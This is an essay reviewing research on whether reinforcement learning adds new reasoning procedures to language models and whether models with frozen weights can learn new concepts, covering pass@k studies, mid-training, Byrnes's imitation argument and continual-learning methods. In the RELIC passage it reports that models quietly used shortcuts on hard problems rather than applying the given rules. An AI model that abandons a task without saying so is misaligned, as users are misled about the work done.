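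The trained models did better on single attempts. The base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, and then overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen because they were strong on AIME, started nearly 30% ahead but lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in geometry problems with pictures.

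On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In a separate run on 2,000 maths problems, training raised accuracy on those problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and none was very good at getting the model to solve in one attempt what the base model could solve in 256. With all six, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Making 32 attempts at each problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

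They also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using *perplexity*:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln P(x_t | x_<t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and P is the base model's probability for each one. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, like the answers the base model was most likely to write. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because it came from only two problems and because a few unlikely but decisive steps barely change the average over a long answer. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives five of those tokens a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.14, although the chance of choosing all five is one in ten billion.

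A different kind of training, *distillation*, did expand what a model could solve. Here, a developer trains one model on text written by a stronger one. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem that Yue and colleagues tested. The Qwen network was therefore capable of better methods that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

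### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a good chance of hitting it in 1,024 attempts:

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

Pass@k may therefore make base models look better than they are. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. On AIME 2024, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, where a solution must pass a series of tests, and the base models caught up there too.

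Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They used CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. Another LLM judged each chain several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, one of the pairs Yue and colleagues had tested.

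The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the solutions. The advantage was less apparent on two easier tests, where the base model also soon reasoned correctly, and it disappeared on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest it disappeared there because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training had used only maths problems with whole-number answers.

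The judge was a small model trained on a reasoning model's output. It may have been biased toward that style of reasoning and may have failed base-model answers that skipped steps. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand and got similar results under stricter and looser rules for combining its verdicts, which reduces this concern. But even with a perfect judge, the results would have shown only that correct reasoning was rarer in the base model, because the base model's score was above zero.

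Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are soundly reasoned. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is then

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.27

and its standard deviation is about 0.44, so the average GRPO scores are:

Sound reasoning: (0.9 − 0.27) / 0.44 ≈ +1.4
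Unsound reasoning: (0.2 − 0.27) / 0.44 ≈ −0.16

One theorem shows that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes sound reasoning more likely, even though nobody checks the reasoning. The theorem applies only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it doesn't show how a model could acquire a kind of reasoning that it never uses.

When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, the model's reasoning on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 steps, or 320 updates of the weights. They take this as a sign that correct reasoning generalises early. The speed of the improvement also suggests that the model had most of that reasoning before the training began.

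### Training for longer

The reinforcement learning runs in these comparisons were fairly short and often covered a single subject. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried a much longer one, called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model so that the trained model could keep moving away from where it began.

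In ProRL, pass@k stalled or fell on some tasks, as in Yue's experiments. These were mostly tasks the starting model was already good at. On other tasks pass@k kept rising, and the trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Wen and colleagues write that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also reported losses on pass@k.

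ProRL v2 continued the experiment. NVIDIA reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics, programming and puzzles, and says the model's answers shared fewer word sequences with its pretraining data. The pass@k gains contradict the claim that RLVR can only sharpen abilities a model already has. The change in wording is less informative, because a model can describe a familiar method in new words.

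NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that longer training also had a limit, with progress slowing after thousands of steps and performance stagnating or starting to get worse. BroRL, NVIDIA's remedy, makes many more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. More attempts let training find rarer solutions, but the model must still produce one.

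### Starting with no successes

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests what reinforcement learning does when a model has no successes to amplify. It uses *DELTA*, a set of artificial programming problems grouped into families, including some where the pretrained model failed every time, even with many attempts. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on such families earned almost no reward for a long time, and then accuracy suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. It calls this *grokking*, a term for a network abruptly learning a task after a long period without visible progress.

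Amplifying an ability the model already has can produce the same sudden climb as discovering a new one. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 0.01%, and each stage of training doubles its odds of success. After seven stages the rate is 1.3%, which is barely visible on a chart. After seven more it is 62%.

A starting rate of 0.01% would also be easy to miss. If a model fails 128 times in a row at one problem, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 2.3%. If it fails 128 times at each of 100 similar problems, the limit falls to about 0.02%. At that rate, a training run with 1,000 attempts per step would still produce a success about every five steps.

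*RL Grokking Recipe* is more persuasive because one of its methods gave partial credit. In a warm-up stage, training rewarded a program for each test it passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. With partial credit, a program that passes three tests out of ten still earns some reward, so the model can build a working procedure from pieces that are each useful. A procedure built this way may be new to the model.

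The researchers then tested whether the new skills transferred. The models did well on other problems from the same family and on problems that combined skills they had learned, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. The hope that reinforcement learning will find the core of general intelligence depends on success with this last kind of problem.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a model can get beyond its base if training helps it with problems it never solves. In 2025, Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues developed one way to do this, which is to show the model the beginning of a worked solution and gradually hide more of it. If a model completes a six-step solution only once in a million attempts, showing it the first five steps can raise that to once in ten. It can learn the last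 step, then the last two, and so on. But somebody has to know the solution already, so this method can only teach known procedures. Training on easier versions of a problem, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did to teach models to follow chains, avoids this drawback.

### Combining skills the model already has

A procedure can be new to a model even if the model already knows each step. In 2025, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine steps it knew. They invented functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the model couldn't have seen them in pretraining. They taught it each function separately, then hid the definitions and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in a row. For example, if g writes each letter twice and f reverses a string, then f(g("cat"))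 is "ttaacc".

After this training, the model got much better at problems with three or more functions in a row, though it had practised only on problems with two. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor supervised training on worked solutions to the same two-function problems produced this improvement. On the harder problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew as both made more attempts, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle, but only if the model already knew the basic operations the puzzle needed.

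The researchers think earlier studies found only sharpening partly because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts. This is a good explanation, and it fits the ProRL results. On such problems, training can add little, and any loss of variety lowers pass@k.

Frontier models still seem to combine skills badly, given how much practice they get. Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that developers keep building more training environments and longer tasks largely because transformers are poor at solving unfamiliar problems by combining familiar ones. Zhang and Khattab would rather have the harness do more of the combining. If it splits a long task into calls that each resemble something the model saw in training, what the model learned on short tasks can work on longer ones and in other fields. This might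 produce a more general system, but part of the general method would be in software outside the weights.

### Experiments that control what pretraining contained

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what data it pretrained its models on, so it is hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Qwen solved some of the easier problems by reasoning or because it had memorized them. Some researchers have therefore pretrained small models themselves.

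In 2025, Rosie Zhao, Alexandru Meterez and colleagues pretrained models on a mixture of maths datasets, each with its own recognisable style. One solved problems by writing Python code, and others explained the solution in words. Reinforcement learning quickly made each model use one style almost all the time, usually the one that gave the most right answers. Smaller models tended to settle on code and larger ones on words. The models became more accurate, but their solutions became less varied. This is a clear example of sharpening, because the researchers knew that every style had come from the pretraining data.

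Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, of Carnegie Mellon University, found conditions under which the result was different. They generated word problems that needed a known number of arithmetic operations and pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 of them. What reinforcement learning did next depended on the difficulty of its problems:

| Problems used in reinforcement learning | Effect |
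|---|---|
| Already covered in pretraining (up to 10 operations) | Better on single attempts, with little or no gain in pass@128 |
| Slightly harder (11 to 14 operations) | A real gain in pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range |
| Much harder | Little gain |

They also varied the setting of the problems, such as a zoo or a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skill to a setting that had made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but not to one that had been absent or almost absent. Similarly, in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments, reinforcement learning worked only once the model had learned the written procedure from a minority of examples.

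The Carnegie Mellon result reconciles much of the earlier evidence. RLVR looks like sharpening when the test problems are within the base model's range, and can add to what the model can do when they are just outside it. However, the models were tiny and the problems artificial, and going from 10 operations to 14 arguably takes only a longer version of the same procedure.

### The stage before reinforcement learning

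By 2026, most developers had added a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model still learns to predict text, but from the best web pages and from *reasoning traces*, which are worked solutions with the intermediate thinking written out. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls mid-training crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. Mid-training overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from complete traces.

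The Carnegie Mellon group tested the idea directly and found that, with the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. This is probably because mid-training makes useful steps common enough for reinforcement learning to find successful combinations of them.

Beren Millidge of Zyphra thinks mid-training deserves much of the credit for reinforcement learning's success. In September 2026, Patel asked Millidge, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill why reinforcement learning had worked so much better than people expected a year before. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Millidge said that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data now take a model about 80% of the way to its final state before reinforcement learning starts. The estimate is informal, but it implies that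 much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning may come from predicting text.

Millidge's other explanation is that reinforcement learning provides a better signal. Supervised training makes a model match every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to why the solution works. Reinforcement learning uses only whether the answer was right, which is the information that matters. This explanation addresses Toby Ord's worry about inefficiency only where the model already has a good procedure for reinforcement learning to select.

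O'Neill, of Baseten, compared learning a task to a phase change, like water freezing. A model's success rate on one task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly because the jumps come at different times. O'Neill also thinks that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. A jump of this size is dramatic, but it would still count as sharpening by Yue's test:

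1 − 0.995^256 ≈ 72%

The model could already solve the task within 256 attempts nearly three times out of four. Whether reinforcement learning sharpened an existing ability or produced a new one may therefore matter less to the model's users than to people asking where its abilities came from.

Schulman, of Thinking Machines, pointed out that reinforcement learning makes models' writing less varied, so that they reuse the same themes and characters' names in their stories. He also worries that many models with downloadable weights now write like Claude because their developers trained them on its output. The same loss of variety appears in mathematics as falling pass@k, and it could be a serious problem for research, where an unusual idea is sometimes the only one that works.

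### Larger runs and a moving baseline

Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would let the trained models overtake their base models for good. Runs are now much larger. Lambert says that developers use around a million environments for training agents, and that reinforcement learning on balance takes more computation than pretraining. For example, the company Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts:

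Pretraining: at most 6,144 × 4 ≈ 24,600 chip-weeks
Reinforcement learning: 10,500 × 4 = 42,000 chip-weeks

These figures show how much effort developers put into reinforcement learning. Their willingness to pay for it suggests that it works, but doesn't show whether it creates new procedures. Outsiders would need the version of a leading model from before reinforcement learning to repeat Yue's comparison on it, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those versions.

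The comparison is also becoming harder to interpret. Lambert doubts that a "true base model", with hardly any ability to write chains of thought, still exists even inside the labs. If mid-training has already taught a model to reason step by step, the model will do well on pass@k, and reinforcement learning will seem to add little. But many of the reasoning traces that models learn from came from earlier models that had gone through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for example, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model to produce R1-Zero, then used that model's reasoning to help start the training of R1.

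Repeating this cycle could produce new abilities, even if each round only strengthens what the model could already do. Suppose a problem needs two unusual methods, and a model uses each of them once in a thousand attempts. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so nobody is likely to see it succeed. If reinforcement learning on simpler problems makes each method 90% reliable, and developers put the results into the next model's training data, that model may solve the harder problem 81% of the time.

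Lambert says the developers of DeepSeek V4 and other models also train specialist models in different fields by reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single student. Distillation did expand what a model could solve in Yue's experiments, so testing one reinforcement learning run in isolation probably underestimates what the whole process can do.

### When new procedures have appeared

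In the most convincing cases, the model could already do parts of a task, and training rewarded it before it could do the whole task. Yuan and colleagues' model knew each string function before it learned to chain them. The Carnegie Mellon models could do ten operations before they learned to do more, and the models in *RL Grokking Recipe* earned partial credit for programs that didn't fully work. Training mostly sharpened existing abilities when the problems were too easy, and the model learned little or nothing when they were too hard and it got no help.

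Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes add a procedure that a model lacked, but these experiments don't show that it can find whatever general intelligence needs. The new procedures were mostly longer or rearranged versions of familiar ones, for problems whose solutions a computer could check within minutes. An algorithm for learning unfamiliar subjects would be a much bigger step, and the experiments didn't reward models for having one.

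## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn new concepts

Studying an unfamiliar subject for a month changes a person's brain, but an LLM that works on one for a month still has the same weights, plus any notes it has written. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that notes can't replace a change in the weights, and that training a model to imitate people can't give it their ability to keep learning.

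### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games. The network looks at the screen s and estimates Q(s, a), the score it can expect from then on if it makes move a. After each move, the software adjusts the network's weights w:

w ← w + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] ∇Q(s, a)

Here α is the step size, r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the new screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 2 points, the move scores 1, and the estimate for the best next move is 3. With γ = 0.99, the update raises the first estimate from 2 toward 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The network starts with random weights and learns to play well over millions of such updates, without examples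 of expert play.

Now suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict the Q-network's moves over its first million steps, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Over the next ten million moves, the Q-network might discover strategies unlike anything it had done before. Byrnes thinks the transformer wouldn't discover them, even with all ten million moves in its context window. The Q-network improves because software changes its weights. The transformer would have to use its activations to compute the effects of those changes, each of which depends on the ones before it.

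An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-learning program and run it. But training a transformer only tries out different weights, and Byrnes doubts that any of them would make it reproduce another large learning algorithm over millions of steps.

A transformer can imitate a few steps, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict what goes with 3. A model that predicts y = wx and starts from w = 0 takes one step of gradient descent, of size 0.2:

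w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

It then predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Attention without the softmax can get the same answer with its weights unchanged. The keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3:

0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6

If each layer does one such step, a network with 96 layers can do 96 of them in a pass, however long its context is. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the problem is therefore the transformer rather than imitation. A network that fed its internal state back into itself could in principle imitate a long course of learning. Byrnes agreed that a billion numbers in one network's state could serve as another network's billion weights, but he strongly doubted that training would ever find this solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

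In the post, Byrnes doesn't argue that LLMs are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. His argument also doesn't apply to a system in which software keeps training the model on new data, because that system's weights change. In the comments, he goes further and says that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to keep learning, and that LLMs in a closed loop couldn't invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights.

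Another commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out an LLM doing eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase, since that work surely involves some learning. Byrnes replied that it needn't involve any learning for somebody who has read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night. He may be right, but his reply makes his view hard to test on ordinary LLMs, because almost anything they do well could come from something they have read.

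### The linear algebra test

Byrnes's thought experiment would be a fairer test. A developer trains an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

The concepts of linear algebra only make sense together. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, so the definition means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector. A student may need weeks to get that far, but her brain changes as she reads, and sentences that meant nothing at first begin to make sense. An LLM's weights don't change as it reads. Byrnes says each forward pass therefore has to make sense of the textbook from scratch, with only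 a fixed number of layers, before producing a token. Any notes the model has written will be just as unintelligible to the next pass. He thinks even the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix wouldn't help.

In the most detailed reply, a commenter whom another reader calls Alex points out that written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first. If the model works out what a matrix does and writes a clear explanation, the early layers can use that explanation in later passes, and the stored keys and values at its final full stop may hold a rich representation of the concept. Alex therefore sees little difference in principle between adding stored activations and updating weights. In the example with the pairs of numbers, the stored pairs did the same job as the weight w = 2. Alex thinks current models are bad at learning this way, but that reinforcement learning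 could favour models that write explanations suited to themselves, detect when one hasn't helped and try another.

Byrnes answered that the model's notes are only more text, so the textbooks and notes together are just a longer textbook. He doesn't believe that any textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. Alex agreed that this would settle the question if it were true. The exchange left Alex slightly less confident, but he still thought such a text might exist for a near-future LLM.

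We can't tell who is right from the number of layers alone. Layers can build on each other across the text, so layer 4 might represent vectors on page 10, and layer 8 might use that to represent matrices on page 30. If each new concept takes four layers, a 96-layer network can build 24 levels of concepts in one pass, and eigenvectors are perhaps five or six levels up. If each takes 30 layers, it can't get past the third level. Nobody knows how many layers a concept takes, and it probably depends on how often training rewarded the model for making sense of unfamiliar terms.

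The model also doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. Suppose it needs to know whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It can look up the rule for multiplying and write down each step:

2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The result (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), so the answer is yes. Byrnes would accept this, since he grants that an LLM can follow the rules of a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing. His prediction is about questions where the model has to work out which steps are worth taking. People usually do that with intuition they have built up over weeks, and it is much less clear that a model can write such intuition down.

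### How much a note can carry

A written token carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal vector can have room for 64,000. To write out one such vector in full, a model would need

64,000 / 17 ≈ 3,800 tokens

Most of those bits are probably not worth keeping. A 500-token note can still hold 8,500 bits, and by naming a familiar idea it can draw on much of what is already in the weights. "It's like a spreadsheet of exchange rates" may be enough for a model that knows about spreadsheets. An unfamiliar concept has no such name, so the model has to build it from ideas it already has.

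Stored activations take up far more room than the text. In a network the size of GPT-3, the keys and values for one token come to

96 layers × 2 × 12,288 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

A 500-token note therefore produces about 2.4 gigabytes of stored activations. But the network computes all of them from the text and its fixed weights, so they contain no information that wasn't already there. Storing them saves the model from repeating a computation, which is useful only if the fixed weights can perform that computation in the first place.

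One reader who found Byrnes's argument convincing asked what would happen if the first layer could look back at the last layer's output for the previous token. The weights would then only have to contain a rule for learning, and the activations could come to represent the new concepts. The reader also wondered why chains of thought couldn't do the same, if such a small change would be enough. The answer depends partly on the 17 bits that each token can carry. Looped transformers already feed whole vectors back, so developers could try this without giving up gradient descent or text prediction.

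### Copying a solution or a way of learning

Researchers were trying to build networks that could learn with frozen weights well before Byrnes's post. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *algorithm distillation*. They recorded reinforcement learning agents improving at a task, and trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the record before it. They then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks of the same kind. It improved from one attempt to the next, often faster than the agents it had learned from.

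This looks like a counterexample to Byrnes, but he considers it misleading because the tasks were so similar. In one of them, an agent moved around a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, looking for a square that gave a reward. The only thing to learn in a new room was which of the 81 squares it was, which takes

log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits

A transformer could do well by learning to search the room and then return to the same square in later attempts. This strategy works well in dark rooms, but it is far from a general way to learn.

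A commenter suggested stronger evidence from Louis Kirsch and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a transformer on records from one task, scrambled the inputs and actions in many ways, and tested it on quite different tasks. Byrnes asked whether the transformer had ever scored much higher than anything it had seen its teacher do. The commenter pointed to a graph but later agreed that they had misread it and that it didn't answer the question. Byrnes said that if you watch a friend spend an hour working out how to beat the last opponent in a video game, and you then win in five minutes by copying the winning strategy, you have learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn.

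He proposed a simple test. Cut off the records while the teacher is still getting better, and see whether the student goes on to improve past that point. Another commenter tried something close to this on a very small scale, using an LSTM and a row of slot machines with different odds. The teacher's rule was always to play the machine with the highest value of

(average payout) + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far and n is how many of them were on that machine. If one machine has paid out on 6 of 10 plays and another on 1 of 2, the values are 1.30 and 2.08, so the rule picks the second machine, which it knows less about. The commenter trained the LSTM on games of 50 plays and reported that it went on learning successfully up to the 100th.

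So a network can pick up a learning rule by imitation, at least when the learner it imitates stores very little. The learner here stores two numbers for each slot machine, while a deep Q-network for Atari has more than a million weights. An LSTM also carries its state forward from step to step, which an ordinary transformer can do only by writing tokens.

Developers can also train a model to keep learning after its weights are frozen, without having it imitate a learner. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) trained transformers on many separate courses of learning, so that they could learn from a new series of examples just by reading it. It reported promising results on seven classification and regression benchmarks. In the same year, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, and it adapted to new ones in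 minutes, about as fast as people. GPT-6 Astra's work on ARC-AGI-3 is more impressive, because it had to discover each game's rules. These results are evidence against a flat claim that frozen models can't learn to learn. But a game lasts hours at most, while Byrnes's claim is about what people learn over years. He says himself that future LLMs might match what people can learn in a minute.

### Models that have never seen the idea

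Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, but some researchers have trained models only on old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built one called talkie, with 13 billion weights, from about 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Researchers can't use it for Byrnes's exact test, because Cayley was writing about matrices in the 1850s. But it should know nothing about computer programming, which also consists of many connected concepts that would be unfamiliar to it.

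The researchers showed the model some short Python programs and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern web pages. All its correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This changed only one character, but it suggests that the model had some concept of reversing a procedure.

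This is roughly what Byrnes would predict. However, the researchers also found that models of this kind got slowly and steadily better at the task as they got bigger, and talkie is small. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (2.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

or a thousandth of GPT-4's. Nor had anyone trained it to reason at length about a programming problem before answering. The result is bad news for the idea that any LLM can pick up a new field from a few pages, but a frontier-sized model that had learned to reason might do much better. There may never be one, because publishers before 1931 didn't produce enough text.

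Demis Hassabis has suggested a harder test: train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A model could fail this test and still be able to learn general relativity from a textbook, as nearly all physicists have.

Learning a language from a book is an easier test. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. In 2024 Google put a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 6, human judges gave the model's translations into Kalamang about 5.5, against 5.6 for a person who had learned from the same materials. For translations into English, the model scored about 4.1 and the person about 5.5.

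Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all of this ability came from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar, which are the part most like a linear algebra textbook. Kalamang words also mostly name familiar things, so a model can translate a lot of the language without forming new concepts.

RELIC, a test that Petty and colleagues (2026) built from artificial grammars, removes even that help. The model reads a list of rules and has to decide whether they can produce a given string. For example, if the rules are that S can become "xy" or "xSy", they can produce "xxyy" but not "xxy". The test grammars can have hundreds of rules. The models' accuracy fell toward chance as the grammars became more complex. On hard problems, the models used shortcuts instead of applying the rules, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting".

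But giving up on a long calculation is different from failing to understand it. Each rule in RELIC is easy, and a model with a code interpreter could write a short program to apply them all, much as GPT-5.4 wrote Python to produce its Brainfuck. This would work because programs that check grammars are a familiar idea. Together with talkie's programs, the results suggest that models use new rules from the context window well when they can connect them to concepts in their weights, and much worse when they can't.

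### Changing the weights during use

If new concepts have to be in the weights, developers could let the weights change. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers curable. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), using the weights (1, 0). Now it has to learn to answer 0 when the input is (1, 1). It currently answers 1, so a step of gradient descent of size 0.5 lowers both weights:

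(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The new answer is right, but the answer to the old question has changed from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would give the right answer to both questions, and training would reach them if it kept repeating the old question. For LLMs, this means mixing old data in with the new. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, to update a model, developers have to retrain it on everything it has already learned as well as the new material, which is slow and expensive.

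A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. This makes it practical to keep a separate adapter for each user, but the model still forgets things it knew. In a 2025 experiment at Meta, teaching a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on a test of old facts by 89%, and LoRA lowered it by 71%. Updating only the few memory entries most relevant to each new fact lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

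Several other methods change a model's weights while it is in use or between uses. In test-time training, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples in each ARC puzzle before the model attempted that puzzle. Doc-to-LoRA, from Sakana AI, uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces an adapter for it, without gradient descent at that point. In SEAL, from MIT, a model writes its own training notes about a text, fine-tunes on them, and learns through reinforcement learning which notes work best.

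*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google researchers that go further. Titans contains a small memory network that updates its weights whenever the input is unexpected. Hope has several sets of weights that change at different speeds, so new material can pass gradually from the fast ones to the slow ones. *Learning, Fast and Slow* divides learning similarly without a new design, by improving the model's prompt quickly and its weights slowly.

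| Method | What the model gained | What happened to older knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Up to six times the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on ARC | The software discards the changes after each puzzle |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Almost always found a fact hidden in a text over four times longer than its context window | The original weights stay as they were |
| SEAL | Answered 47% of questions about texts it could no longer see, up from 33% | Got worse at earlier texts as it learned new ones |
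| Hope's memory, added to Llama 3 | Learned Manchu and then Kalamang from the context | Kept nearly all of its Manchu, which the ordinary model lost |
| Fast-Slow Training | Needed up to three times less data than reinforcement learning alone | Drifted up to 70% less from the original model, and forgot less |

These are real gains, and the Manchu result is the most relevant because the model had to keep one body of knowledge while acquiring another. But most of the tests measure whether a model remembers facts or adapts to a short task. When a commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes said it wasn't what he meant by continual learning. He meant a system that can start from nothing and keep building new knowledge on top of old for as long as it runs, and he said "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5." None of the methods in the table has done anything comparable to that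 kind of learning. The experiments were also small: the largest version of Titans had 760 million weights, and the largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion.

Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because companies now serve many people at once by running their requests through the same weights. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, while a LoRA adapter with 0.4% as many weights takes up 8 gigabytes, so companies will probably try adapters first.

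Others think that changing the weights during use may not be necessary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and good notes can replace it for most practical purposes. It proposes training a model to do one task, write notes, and do another task with those notes, with a reward that depends on both tasks. This is close to what Alex had in mind, though nobody has tested the proposal. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, predicts that reasoning models that look up the right material will "look indistinguishable from continual learning". That seems plausible for learning somebody's preferences or the layout of a company's files, because the model already has the concepts it needs. Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) treat changing the weights and learning from context as complementary, and cite studies in which learning from context generalises better from a few examples.

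### Whether a loop of retraining is a new algorithm

A company could also keep training its model for as long as people use it. Each night, software would collect what the model had worked out that day, fine-tune the weights on this and some older data, and deploy the new version the next morning.

Byrnes would count this as a different kind of algorithm from an LLM with frozen weights, because the learning would come from the code that chooses the data and repeatedly runs gradient descent. He expects true continual learning, when someone invents it, to be code of this kind. He would say the imitation argument was right, because the developers had written a learner themselves instead of relying on imitation to produce one.

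Others would say that almost nothing had changed, because the network, the loss and gradient descent would be the same as before and only the training schedule would be new. One reader who has long been sceptical about learning from context alone now leans toward betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. Another pointed out that companies already run a slow version of the loop. A scientist who studied ChatGPT over several years, without knowing that OpenAI kept replacing the model, would conclude that it learned from its mistakes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Whether ChatGPT qualifies depends on whether "the system" means one set of weights or the whole series of models and the people who train them.

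The two answers are compatible because the loop changes the system as a whole but not the core of the learning procedure. The second answer is more useful for judging whether researchers still need a major new idea. If a nightly loop did produce an expert in a new field, that would show that existing ideas were enough.

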